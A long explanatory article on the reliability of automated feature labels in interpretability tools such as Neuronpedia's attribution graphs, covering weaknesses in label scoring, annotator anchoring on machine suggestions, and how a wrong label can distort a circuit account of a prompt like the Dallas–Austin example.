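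An accurate label can still score low on faithfulness, because amplifying one feature may not be enough to change what the model writes about. The measure also counts only increases, as Puri and colleagues acknowledge, so a correct label for the feature in the Dallas graph that makes "Austin" less likely would get no credit for that effect.

### Newer labels on attribution graphs

Patel and colleagues tested labels for transcoder features from 15 Gemma-2-2B graphs that people had already annotated. GPT-5 mini wrote a new label for each feature from five activating texts, the tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses, and the graph's prompt. Neuronpedia's explainer is not given the prompt, so these are not the labels on the site.

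In the first test, a language model saw the evidence for one feature and ten labels, nine of which belonged to other features. It picked the correct label 79.9% of the time, where chance is 10%. In the second, it saw one label and ten texts, five from the feature's strongest activations and five from other features. It had to pick the five that belonged to the label and got 85.4% of them right, where chance is 50%. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1, the model did slightly better on the first test (0.78) than on the second (0.71).

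The first test only requires a feature's own label to fit better than nine others, so subtracting these figures from 100% doesn't show that 15–20% of labels are wrong. If a Texas feature has the vague label "place names" and the other nine labels concern verbs, punctuation and sport, the judge will easily pick "place names". But if the other nine include "Texas cities" and "Texas law", the judge may well choose one of those, even when the feature's own label is accurate.

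In the second test, each of the ten texts strongly activates some feature, so the judge never has to decide whether the label fits an ordinary text or explains the weaker activations that make up most of a feature's activity. The judge is also given the number of correct texts, five, so it can pick the five closest matches without checking whether any of them fits the label.

Both tests would miss a problem with one label in the Dallas graph. GPT-5 mini labelled a feature "capital (economics)", and the feature's strongest activations are on the word "capital" in texts about loans, markets and production. A judge would easily match the label to those texts. But "capital" in the Dallas prompt means a seat of government, so the label, though accurate for the corpus, is misleading in a graph meant to explain only that prompt.

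*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) gives some idea of how often automated labels are bad. The study trained models to describe features, using existing automated labels as the reference answers. The researchers examined 100 cases in which the new description had scored poorly. They attributed 43.5% to automated labels that were too vague or wrong, and 11% to the judge. Errors by the trained models accounted for nearly all the rest, including 18% in which the feature fired so rarely that there was little to learn from.

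The researchers chose these cases for their low scores, so 43.5% is not an error rate for labels in general. But among these cases, when a new description contradicted the existing label, the label was wrong about as often as the description. Anyone who uses automated labels as ground truth will probably see something similar.

### Would a score identify the bad labels?

Neuronpedia shows no scores for the transcoder features in most of its graphs. Adding them would be useful if scores reliably distinguished good labels from bad ones, but the evidence that they do is weak.

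Soon after OpenAI published its labels for GPT-2 XL, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) made the first serious check of them in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They sampled 300 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of the collection. They tested each label on sentences that contained a matching word and on sentences known to activate the neuron. The neurons fired on 64% of the matching words, and only 50% of the words that activated them matched the label. One neuron labelled "days of the week" did not fire on "Thursday". Among these high-scoring labels, those with higher scores were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1).

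They also looked for causal effects. For a neuron labelled as responding to years, for instance, they could give the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" and replace the neuron's activation with its value from a prompt about a different year. If the neuron represented the year, the answer should change to match. They found no evidence that the neurons played the roles their labels implied. This work is old, and neurons are harder to label than transcoder features. The error rates are therefore weak evidence about current labels, and the reason for the high scores is more relevant.

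OpenAI had scored each label on ten texts, five with the strongest activations and five at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the label "years 2000 and 2001". The label is half wrong, but the score will reveal this only if "2001" happens to turn up in one of the five random texts. If a share *q* of all texts contain it, the probability is

1 − (1 − *q*)⁵ ≈ 5*q*

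With *q* at 0.1%, the probability is 0.5%. The other 99.5% of the time, the label can get a perfect score.

*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) points out a related problem with balanced test sets. These sets usually contain as many activating texts as non-activating ones, while real features are inactive nearly all the time. Suppose a feature fires on 100 texts out of 10,000, and its label classifies 90% of both kinds correctly. The label's accuracy on a balanced set is 90%. On the full 10,000, it picks out 90 activating texts and 990 non-activating ones, so only about one in twelve of the texts that fit the label activates the feature.

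Selecting labels by score doesn't seem to help much. Puri and colleagues compared the top 10% of neuron labels by simulation score with their whole sample of labels for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The top labels were only slightly better on clarity and responsiveness, and they were worse on purity.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of them with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels by fuzzing, a test in which software marks some tokens in a text and a judge decides whether they fit the label. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the trained versions scored higher in the smallest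 ones.

Labels for a random model's features can be correct even though the model has learned nothing. The model still represents the same word in much the same way each time, so a feature can respond to that word, and a label that names the word is then correct. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random models tended to fire on one or a few specific tokens, whereas features in trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. They explicitly don't claim that dictionaries for trained models capture only such simple features. But their result shows that simple features alone can produce a high average score, so a high average gives little reassurance about the labels for abstract features in the middle of a graph.

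The most recent criticism concerns Neuronpedia's own scores. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. The test-building software marked about 3.6 tokens in each non-activating text but 1.9 in each activating one, so a rule can classify the texts by counting marks, without using the label. Given the number of marks in the non-activating texts, this rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels.

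The comparison is a little unfair to the judges, because the rule uses a number they weren't given. A version without that number still scored higher than the judges on 500 new features, 0.902 to 0.844, though the result was inconclusive on a small set of runs for Gemma-2-2B. Simulation scores have a similar weakness. Neuronpedia cuts its example texts so that the strongest activation usually falls on the ninth of 17 tokens, and a simulator that always predicts a peak there gets an average correlation of 0.732 without any label.

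A score of 0.84 doesn't mean that a label is 84% right, because a rule that ignores the label can score higher. Chen didn't find that the judges were counting marks, and the one judge tested without the clue scored about the same. The study also doesn't show that published rankings of features or dictionaries are wrong.

Chen proposes rerunning each test with the labels shuffled, so that every feature gets another feature's label. A score is evidence about the label only if it beats every simple rule and the shuffled version does not. On ordinary passages without the position clue, one commercial model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it used the real labels, and 0.013 when it used shuffled ones. The labels did contain information about the features, but far less than the original scores suggested.

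## How does a label on a hosted graph become an account of a mechanism?

On Neuronpedia, a user can check every automated label against the evidence the site provides, or build an account of a whole circuit without checking any. The site shows the label first, and accepting it takes no effort. Other people who open the shared graph can see how the annotator grouped the features, but they may not be able to tell whether a person or a language model wrote each feature's label.

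### From prompt to supernode

Generating and pruning a graph don't involve labels. The user types a prompt, clicks "Generate Graph" and gets a graph a few seconds later. The software traces the ten most likely next tokens, or a smaller number if they already make up 95% of the probability. The user can then change the pruning threshold to show more or fewer nodes.

Hovering over a node shows its label, and clicking on it shows the evidence. The interface that Hanna and colleagues describe has four panes. One shows the whole graph, and another lists the nodes that most affect the selected node and those it most affects. A third, the evidence pane, shows the selected feature's example texts, output tokens and some summary statistics. The last holds the subgraph, the small diagram the user is building.

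The evidence pane shows only one feature at a time. This matters most in the middle layers, where annotators often interpret a feature by its neighbours in the graph. Unless they have opened the neighbours too, they are interpreting one feature by the labels of others.

The user adds a node to the subgraph by pinning it. In the version of the interface that comes with Hanna and colleagues' library, this means holding Ctrl and clicking the node. Holding G and clicking several nodes combines them into a supernode, which the user can rename by clicking the text below it. The user can change the label of a single node with an "Edit" button.

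Users edit labels in the evidence pane, so anyone who rewrites a label has the evidence on screen. Keeping a label takes no clicks. The subgraph pane, where the user sees the pinned nodes together, shows their labels and connections but not their texts. An unedited label could therefore mean that the annotator read the texts and agreed with the label, or that nobody read them.

### What the tutorials advise

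"Attribution Graphs for Dummies" is a two-part YouTube series in which researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the interpretability company Goodfire show newcomers how to generate and analyse graphs. Lin (2025) announced it on 6 August 2025 in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) cites the series for an estimate that an experienced circuit tracer needs about two hours per prompt.

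Two hours is enough to open every feature in a small graph but not in a large one. An annotator would have just under three minutes per feature for the Dallas graph that Patel and colleagues pruned to 42 features, but only about 12 seconds at their looser threshold, which leaves around 585. In practice, people have to choose which features to open, and the quickest way is to go by the labels. A wrong label can therefore lead an annotator to skip a feature as well as to misread it.

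Several of the presenters also contributed to the multi-laboratory review that came out with the series. In it, Lindsey and colleagues advise treating a graph as a source of hypotheses to confirm and refine with other methods, such as interventions or linear probes (simple classifiers trained to detect a chosen concept in the model's activity). This advice concerns the account as a whole, but they don't give a procedure for checking individual labels. They also leave open whether grouping and validation could be made more systematic.

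### What a shared graph records

To share an annotated graph, the user copies its web address. Hanna and colleagues explain that in their interface the address contains all the information about the circuit, and their paper links to the Dallas graph in this form, so it is possible to see exactly what the link records. It contains:

- the name of the graph and two display thresholds
- the pinned nodes, each identified by layer, feature number and token position
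- the name and members of each supernode

The link contains no labels for individual features and doesn't record who made the annotation, when, or which features they examined. Neuronpedia also has buttons for saving and loading subgraphs, but Lin doesn't mention any record of who wrote the labels there either.

When a reader opens the link and hovers over a feature, the label they see is presumably Neuronpedia's current default. If so, the label can change after the annotator has finished. For example, a graph annotated before Neuronpedia changed its default labels in June 2025 may now display labels the annotator never saw.

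Neuronpedia records the origin of a label on the feature's page. For example, *GEMMA-2-2B · 1-GEMMASCOPE-RES-16K · 8273* gives the label "references to nodes in a graph or network" for a sparse autoencoder feature. It also lists the labelling method, the explainer model (GPT-4o mini), the account that requested the label ("@bot") and the note "No Scores". Users can request a new label from a model of their choice. Readers can therefore see which model wrote the current label, but not which label the graph's annotator started from or whether they relied on it.

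Labels may also come from uploaded graphs. According to Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators*, users can upload graphs made with other libraries, models or transcoders, as long as the model has an entry on the site. A validator checks the file for errors and missing fields, but not for whether the labels are right. The public menu also includes graphs from Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the researchers generally trusted human labels more than automated ones. Graphs that look alike on the site can therefore have labels produced in quite different ways.

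### How many people use it, and for what

Lin reported that users had generated almost 5,000 graphs by 13 June 2025, within weeks of the tool's release. The total had passed 7,000 by early August, so growth had slowed to about 2,000 graphs in eight weeks, probably because many of the first users were just trying the tool out. Neuronpedia does not seem to have published a later total, and there is no count of how many graphs users annotated.

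In June 2025, the tool could generate graphs only for Gemma-2-2B. Neuronpedia added Qwen3-4B in August, at first with a limit of 64 tokens per prompt. In April 2026, Lin and colleagues added the graphs with attention nodes for Qwen3-1.7B. For each attention node, the site lists the features that caused the model to attend from one position to another. These lists fill in some of what the original graphs leave out, but they give the annotator a second set of features to interpret.

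The most important addition for checking an account was steering, which came in August 2025 and was at first available only for Gemma-2-2B. Users can now suppress or amplify a node or supernode from the graph page and see how the output changes. They can also steer with a feature that isn't in the graph by searching for it, choosing a token position and setting a strength. The search presumably relies on labels, in which case a label can determine which feature an intervention uses, as well as how people interpret the result.

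### The public Dallas graph

Neuronpedia's graph tool opens on an annotated version of the Dallas prompt, with the user name "mh2parker" displayed next to it. It is probably the most widely seen example of a finished annotation. The version linked from the paper by Hanna and colleagues has 22 pinned feature nodes, along with the tokens "capital", "state" and "Dallas" and one output. Five supernodes contain 19 of the feature nodes:

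| Supernode | Feature nodes | Fires on | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 5 | "capital" | 1, 3, 4, 6, 15 |
| state | 2 | "state" | 0, 6 |
| Texas | 6 | "Dallas" | 4, 7, 14, 16, 19, 20 |
| preposition followed by place name | 2 | "is" | 18, 19 |
| capital cities / say a capital city | 4 | "is" | 7, 16, 17, 21 |

Birardi and Paulo describe the annotation as having 21 features in one place and 22 in another. The counts seem to differ because feature 15589 of layer 20 is pinned twice in the link, at "Dallas" and at "is", which makes 22 nodes but 21 distinct features. The annotator put the "Dallas" node in the "Texas" group and left the "is" node ungrouped.

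The supernode names describe different kinds of things. "Texas" describes the role of six features that fire on the word "Dallas". "Preposition followed by place name" probably describes the texts in which its two features usually fire, because on this prompt they fire on "is", which isn't a preposition. A reader has to work out from the edges what these two features contribute to the answer "Austin".

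The last group includes feature 21:5943, which has the default label "cities". The annotator's name for the group is more specific and allows for both possible roles, responding to capital cities and promoting them. The name could have come from the feature's promoted tokens, since the first three are all capitals. But the link doesn't show which label the annotator saw first, or whether they saw one.

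Hanna and colleagues write that they used cross-layer transcoders for the Dallas prompt and labelled the features manually, but their public graph page lists the graph under Google DeepMind's single-layer transcoders. The manual labelling they describe may therefore apply to a different version of the graph.

### How much of the graph the annotation covers

Neuronpedia calculates two scores for a subgraph. For the public Dallas annotation, Birardi and Paulo report a completeness of 0.70 and a replacement of 0.30.

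Completeness measures how much of the input to the chosen nodes comes from other chosen features. It gives more weight to nodes with more influence on the output:

completeness = Σ *w*(*t*) × *g*(*t*) / Σ *w*(*t*), over all chosen nodes *t*

where *w*(*t*) is the influence of node *t* on the output, and *g*(*t*) is the share of its incoming edges, by strength, that comes from the chosen features. In an invented example with two nodes, one has an influence of 3 and gets 90% of its input from chosen features. The other has an influence of 1 and gets 10%. The completeness is (3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1) / 4 = 0.70.

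Replacement measures how much of the influence runs all the way from the prompt to the output through the chosen features. Every path traced back from the output ends either at a token of the prompt or at an error node. When Lindsey and colleagues calculate this score for a pruned graph, they add the contribution of each removed feature to the error node at the same layer and position. The score is then

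replacement = *I*(tokens) / (*I*(tokens) + *I*(errors))

where *I* is the total influence on the output. The same approach works for a subgraph, with everything the annotator left out counted as error.

Replacement tends to be lower than completeness because a single missing feature breaks a path. If 70% of the influence stays within the chosen features at each step, only 0.7³, or about 34%, remains within them over three steps. A replacement of 0.30 means that 70% of the influence on the output passes through error nodes or features that aren't in the annotation. Some of these are probably generic features that would add little to the explanation. Even so, the five supernodes summarize only part of the computation.

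Neither score depends on the labels, so renaming the "Texas" group "France" would leave both unchanged. The scores help identify whether an annotator has left out too much, but they can't be used to check whether the annotator has interpreted the features correctly.

### The 15 reference graphs

The library by Hanna and colleagues also comes with a notebook of annotated Gemma-2-2B graphs and interventions. Patel and colleagues took 15 human-annotated graphs from it to use as a reference set, which doesn't include Dallas. The prompts are all short:

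- three are analogies, such as "Mexico:peso :: Europe:"
- three ask which sport Michael Jordan plays, in English, French and Spanish
- three test whether the verb agrees with its subject, as in "The keys on the cabinet"
- two ask for the season after spring, in French and Spanish
- two are single-digit sums
- one is an acronym
- one, "The guitarist knew the song", could either end there or continue with "is"

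On average, the annotators put 33.7 features into 6.6 groups. Some of the groups are broad. In one of the graphs about seasons, the annotators named one group "seasons / words relating to specific times of year", which doesn't single out summer, the answer. In "Mexico:Spanish :: US:", they combined features for countries, nationalities and languages that a finer grouping would separate.

These graphs are the closest thing to a standard for annotation, but they are a limited test of labels. They were chosen to demonstrate the method, so they probably show it working better than it does on a typical prompt. Neither paper reports how many people annotated each graph, whether they started from automated labels, or whether a second person would have made the same groups. When Patel and colleagues scored the human groups, they also had GPT-5 mini write new descriptions of the features, so the scores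 don't measure how accurate the annotators' own names were.

### Accounts built on hosted graphs

Published accounts differ considerably in how they treat labels. Hanna and colleagues are the most explicit. They write that they labelled the Dallas graph by hand, but don't say whether they looked at automated labels first. They then ran the intervention that changed "Austin" to "Sacramento". Their chart of the results is headed with a reworded prompt, "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", so they seem to have tested a close variant of the prompt in the annotated graph.

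Their second case study is the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al". The shared graph has 29 feature nodes in four groups: "sports", "play", "basketball" and the largest, "Spanish / non-English text", with 13 nodes. To test the last group, they set its features to −2 times their original values throughout the prompt. The model then continued in English with "basket for the Boston Celtics" instead of its normal Spanish continuation, "baloncesto en la NBA".

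This is good evidence that the group as a whole keeps the output in Spanish. But the group's name could describe features for Spanish or features for any language other than English, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them because suppressing either kind could produce English text. An annotator could look for the same features in the French version of the prompt, which is in the reference set.

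In the August 2025 post that introduced steering, Lin tested a Dallas graph from the website. Suppressing the "capital" supernode made the model answer "Texas", and suppressing the "Texas" supernode made it answer "Albany", the capital of New York. Lin then added a California feature from outside the graph, and the answer became "Sacramento". This last result is also some evidence that the added feature was labelled correctly, because a mislabelled feature would be unlikely to produce California's capital. Lin describes the results as strong evidence for the account but not proof. The post doesn't say who wrote the labels.

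Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* uses graphs to study how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number greater than 11. The study had an unusual advantage because earlier research had already explained this behaviour by other means. Goodfire built its graphs with its own software, and a GPT-2 graph from its researchers was one of the first examples of a graph uploaded to Neuronpedia.

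In their summary of this work, Lindsey and colleagues describe the features by both their inputs and their effects. One feature fires only when the first year ends in a number close to 11, and it suppresses smaller numbers and promotes larger ones. Another promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. The resulting explanation differed somewhat from the earlier one, particularly because some features respond to such a narrow range of years. They mention neither automated labels nor an intervention in the summary.

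Some work on hosted graphs doesn't need labels. Lin and colleagues describe "circuit-motifs", a tool by Michael Kenney that loads any graph in Neuronpedia's format and applies network motif analysis. This method, from systems biology, finds small patterns of connections that recur in a network. The patterns depend on the edges, so a wrong label would matter only once someone tried to explain what a pattern does.

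A label plays a much larger part in the account that Alagbe, Lawrence and colleagues give in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Analogical Reasoning in Gemma-2-2B* (2026). They compared Neuronpedia graphs for five analogies, including "Paris is to France as Berlin is to" and "Fish is to water as bird is to". They found 180 features active on all five prompts and 510 active on at least three, and they describe the 180 as a shared circuit for analogical reasoning.

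One of these is feature 5793 in layer 5, labeled "analogies". The summary of *Mechanistic Interpretability of Analogical Reasoning in Gemma-2-2B* presents the feature as "direct evidence of a reusable relational reasoning primitive", but gives no source for the label and mentions no intervention. If the label is Neuronpedia's default for a feature in such an early layer, the explainer wrote it from the feature's strongest activations, without access to the tokens the feature promotes.

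Comparing several prompts is a sensible way to address the limits of a single graph, and the feature's recurrence is evidence beyond its label. But all five prompts use the same wording, "is to … as … is to", so a feature could be active on all of them because it responds to that phrase. Many of the 180 features might also be active on prompts unrelated to analogies. Testing analogies in different wording, as well as unrelated prompts, would help to separate these possibilities. To find out whether the feature contributes to the reasoning, researchers could suppress it and check whether the model gets analogies wrong but can still answer simple questions about the same countries and capitals.

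## Does seeing a machine's label first change what an annotator decides?

It probably does, but there seems to be no published experiment in which people annotate features or attribution graphs both with and without automated labels. The best evidence comes from other annotation tasks, where people who correct a machine's suggestions tend to fix some errors and keep others. In a study of grammatical annotation, trained annotators left more than a third of the machine's apparent errors uncorrected.

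Anthropic's researchers generally trusted human labels more than automated ones. But when an annotator sees an automated label and keeps it, the resulting human label may not be much more reliable than the automated one.

### The closest evidence on features

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three interpretability researchers to judge automated labels for features of Gemma-2-9B. Each feature came with example texts and with labels from three language models. Two of the researchers read the texts first and formed their own idea of the feature. The third read the labels first and later reversed three decisions.

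For one of these features, the labels centred on the word "missing". The researcher looked for that pattern in the texts, found few matches and rejected the labels. On closer inspection, the texts expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", so the labels were right. Kim and colleagues attribute the three reversals to anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. Here it led the researcher to reject a good label, whereas the usual worry is that people will accept a bad one.

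Three decisions by one person are weak evidence, particularly because the researchers chose what to read first. The labels were also sometimes useful. One researcher who normally started from the texts could find no pattern for one feature, so they took a candidate from the labels, checked it against the texts and rejected it.

Other studies of people and feature labels address different questions. For *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated the plausibility of automated interpretations of 40 features, and their ratings differed by at most one point on 92.5% of them. Both rated the same interpretations, so their agreement doesn't show that either would have arrived at them independently. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) compares two label formats in a study with 24 experts. The study includes only features with accurate labels in both formats, so it can't show what happens when a label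 is wrong.

### Do suggestions save time?

Linguists have long used pre-annotation, in which a machine annotates first and people correct its output. In 1993, the Penn Treebank team, which built a large collection of grammatically annotated English, reported that correcting automatic tags was much faster than tagging from scratch, but recent results are mixed.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 online workers identify the themes of excerpts from community conversations. In the main experiment, the workers applied a list of 20 themes to 200 excerpts about Covid-19 and vaccination. Some worked unaided, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, either as text or already highlighted on the form. The unaided workers took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt, and those with suggestions took 66 to 79. Some of the extra time may have been spent rating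 the quality of the suggestions, which only the assisted workers had to do. The assisted workers also felt more confident in their answers.

*Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025) examines annotation for FrameNet, a database that describes words by the situations they evoke. It also concludes that saving time is not the best argument for pre-annotation. Annotators accepted only 6.6% of the automatic annotations unchanged and discarded 19.7%. For most of the others, they kept some parts and reworked the rest, which takes time.

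*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* reports a randomised crossover trial in which seventeen clinical research staff searched patients' notes for side effects with and without suggestions from an AI system. With the suggestions, the median time per note fell from 428 seconds to 242, and both accuracy and agreement improved.

A likely reason for the difference is that much of the work with clinical notes is finding the relevant passage, which a suggestion can make much quicker, whereas an excerpt from a conversation is short enough to read in full. Feature labels fall between these cases because the time they save depends on how carefully the annotator checks them. They save a lot of time if the annotator doesn't open the example texts, but that is also when errors are most likely to get through. They save much less if the annotator reads the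 texts to check each label.

### Why agreement can rise while accuracy falls

Researchers often treat agreement between annotators as a sign of quality. This makes sense if the annotators work independently, because they are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. But if they all start from the same suggestion, they can agree just because they all kept it.

In an invented example, annotators working alone label 80% of features correctly, and their mistakes never match. Any two of them agree on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of features. Both then receive the same suggestions, 60% of which are right. Each accepts a suggestion without thinking 70% of the time and otherwise judges alone. The accuracy of each annotator is now

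0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 66%

and the two agree on

0.7² + 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.6 × 0.8) + 0.3² × 0.8² ≈ 75%

of features. The first term covers features where both accept the suggestion. The second covers those where one accepts it and the other independently reaches the same answer, and the third those where both judge alone. Agreement has risen by 11 percentage points, while accuracy has fallen by 14.

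Real annotators also agree more when they see a machine's labels first. In the Penn Treebank study, they agreed on 92.8% of tags when working from scratch and 96.5% when correcting a machine's. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, the themes chosen by at least three of five workers overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% when the workers were unaided and by 81–87% when they saw GPT-4's suggestions. For themes chosen by all five, the overlap rose from 8% to 38% when the suggestions were already highlighted.

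This can also make a model look better than it is. GPT-4's average F1 score, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.47 against the unaided workers' labels and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. The suggestions could also change a study's conclusions, since the number of excerpts labeled as being about basing vaccine decisions on data rose from 4 to 19. The themes are a matter of interpretation, so the experiment doesn't show whether the assisted labels were less accurate, but it does show that people's approval of GPT-4's labels was not independent evidence that those labels were right.

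### Do people catch the errors?

*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) tested accuracy more directly. Five students trained in linguistics marked the grammatical structure of 360 sentences. For each sentence, one student annotated from scratch, another reviewed that annotation, and two more reviewed the output of two different parsers (programs that analyse grammar). The reviewers didn't know whether an annotation came from a person or a machine.

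Measured against the version that started from a human annotation, 17.7% of one parser's grammatical links were wrong, but students who reviewed that parser's output changed only 10.8%. For the other parser, the figures were 18.0% and 12.1%. Some of the differences may have been reasonable alternatives, so the fifth student ranked the competing versions without knowing their source. That student preferred the human-based version in 57–64% of disagreements, depending on the parser and the type of annotation.

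The results were worst when a reviewer had approved an annotation that only one parser produced. In those cases, the judges preferred the human-based version 74–85% of the time, compared with only 52–58% when both parsers had produced the same annotation. Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest that people review the annotations on which several parsers agree and annotate the rest from scratch.

The Penn Treebank's creators had instead found that correcting a machine's tags gave better results than starting from scratch. But unlike in the 2016 study, no second person reviewed their from-scratch annotations. Part of the apparent benefit of pre-annotation may simply come from having two parties work on each answer.

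People also catch a machine's errors far more often when the errors are easy to recognise. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure supposedly extracted by AI. The researchers had planted errors in some of the figures. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that broke the rules for which emissions to count, even though the rules were on the screen.

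People who were more sceptical of AI did better, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong figures. A bonus for accuracy made no clear difference. Participants rejected fewer figures, including fewer correct ones, when they had to enter the correct value themselves. Everyone in the study saw suggestions, so Beck and colleagues can't say how many of the same mistakes people would have made alone.

Whether suggestions help depends on how often they are right and how well people distinguish the good ones from the bad. Let *p* be the accuracy of an annotator working alone, *s* the share of suggestions that are right, and *a* and *b* the shares of right and wrong suggestions that the annotator accepts without further thought. The change in accuracy is

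*s* × *a* × (1 − *p*) − (1 − *s*) × *b* × *p*

The first part is the gain from right suggestions on features the annotator would have got wrong, and the second is the loss from wrong suggestions on features the annotator would have got right. In the example above, *a* and *b* were both 0.7, so accuracy fell. If the annotator accepted only 20% of the wrong suggestions, accuracy would rise from 80% to 82%, even though the suggestions are less accurate than the annotator.

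This may explain why suggestions worked well in the clinical studies, since a record often contains a passage that answers the question. *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* reports gains in both speed and accuracy with a model that cited the patient's notes for each answer. Four clinicians each reviewed ten patients by hand and corrected the model's output for ten others. The study was small, but it suggests that showing the evidence next to the suggestion is a good idea.

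### What carries over to attribution graphs

Graph annotators are often experts, unlike the online workers in the 2025 studies. Their expertise probably helps, but the students in the 2016 study had two months of training and months of annotation experience, and they still kept too much of the parsers' output. Earlier research on anchoring also found smaller but nonzero effects in experts. Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether experts would resist suggestions better than their workers did.

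Graph annotators can also open the evidence for each feature and test their explanations with interventions. But participants in the grammar and emissions studies could see the evidence the whole time, whereas Neuronpedia shows the label first. The students also had to mark every line they approved, which was meant to stop them from accepting lines passively. Neuronpedia doesn't require annotators to mark their approval of seed labels.

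The errors in feature labels are probably more like the emissions figures that broke the rules than like swapped digits. An annotator can easily see that "verbs" is wrong for a feature that fires on city names, but it is harder to notice that "cities" should be "say a city".

Relying on suggestions only where several machines agree could also partly work for feature labels. Disagreement, such as Neuronpedia's labels "Citations and numbers" and "say '8'" for the same feature, is a clear sign that someone should look at the evidence. Agreement is less reassuring, because explainers that see the same strongest activations can miss the same things.

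The biggest difference is that a feature has no agreed correct label. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examines 722 features that experts had labelled by hand. The experts used only 235 different labels, and gave 101 features the label "plural nouns". The annotators' notes on some of these mention algebra or scientific contexts. If one annotator keeps "plural nouns" and another changes it to "plural nouns in algebra", both could be right. Researchers therefore can't measure accuracy by counting how often people edit a label, or by comparing their labels with an answer key.

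### An experiment that would settle the matter

The most direct test would give the same graphs to different annotators under three conditions:

| Condition | What annotators see | What it would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Texts, output tokens and edges, but no labels | What people conclude from the evidence alone |
| Shown | The same evidence with the usual automated labels | The effect of labels as they are now |
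| Altered | The same as "shown", but with one label in five deliberately wrong | How many wrong labels survive, and how much harm they do |

Each person would annotate three graphs, one in each condition. The order and the pairing of graphs with conditions would vary between people. The prompts should be new, since most experts already know the answer for Dallas. With 24 annotators and three graphs of 40 features, each graph would have eight annotators per condition, and the altered condition would produce 192 decisions about wrong labels. At the one to two hours per graph that Patel and colleagues cite, the experiment would take 72 to 144 hours of expert time. *Semantic Regexes* also had 24 experts, so recruiting that many should be possible.

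The altered labels would have to resemble real errors, as the planted figures in the emissions study did, because random labels would be too easy to spot. They could be slightly too broad, confuse a feature's input with its output, or use the wrong sense of a word. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) provides a precedent for including misleading information. It describes an experiment on explanations of image classifiers in which people who saw uninformative explanations were worse at predicting a classifier's decisions than people who saw none.

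Software should record whether annotators open the evidence before they accept a label. If misled annotators never looked, the interface could require them to open the texts. Those who looked and were still misled need better evidence or no label.

Speed is easy to measure, and agreement could be the share of feature pairs that two annotators both group together or both keep apart. To measure accuracy, researchers could ask the annotators to use their labels to predict which new sentences will activate a feature and how an intervention will change the output, then run the model to check. They should also include some features for simple addition, whose labels they can check against every possible sum.

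The usual label scores would be a poor substitute. In *automating interpretability with agents 2*, Parkhamchuk and Payne had experts write labels for 27 features using Neuronpedia's tools. A language model used these labels to identify activating texts with 58% accuracy, compared with 85% for automated labels. They think the experts' labels were often better but too detailed for the model to apply. For instance, the automated label "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%, while an expert's label that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%. If the experiment used such a score, the "shown" condition could score higher just because its labels were shorter.

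A fourth condition could show the labels only after annotators have written their own. Annotators for *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels speaker characteristics in several languages, worked this way to avoid anchoring. The model's suggestions still helped them find clues they had overlooked, such as an Italian sentence, "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggested that the speaker was vegetarian. Annotating graphs in this order would lose most of the time that labels save, so it may be practical only for the features that matter most to the account.

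## How can one wrong label distort a whole circuit account?

A wrong label distorts the account because people use labels to decide which features to keep, group and test, even though the label doesn't change any number in the attribution graph. The test can then seem to confirm the mistake, since suppressing a group of features usually has the expected effect even if one of them is mislabeled. The harm depends on the kind of error and on what the account claims.

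### Five ways for a label to be wrong

Some labels are false. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* distinguishes these from noisy or ambiguous labels, which fit only part of the evidence. A false label is easy to catch if it clashes with the prompt. An annotator who sees a feature labelled "verbs" fire on the word "Dallas" will probably inspect the feature. But a false label of "Texas" would fit the prompt, so the annotator would have no obvious reason to check it.

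A label can also be too broad or too narrow. In the Dallas graph, Patel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini label one feature "City / city-list", but found that it was polysemantic, firing on New York, Mumbai, Chicago, London and others. Another feature, labelled "Dallas (city)", also fires weakly on mentions of Texas and its counties. This matters because the usual account of this prompt depends on a step from Dallas to Texas, and some of that step may already have happened inside a feature labelled only "Dallas". Ameisen and colleagues think their own labels are typically "much too coarse" to account for exactly when features fire. They also describe the opposite problem, in which some addition features seemed to respond to only a few inputs because those inputs were very common in the texts.

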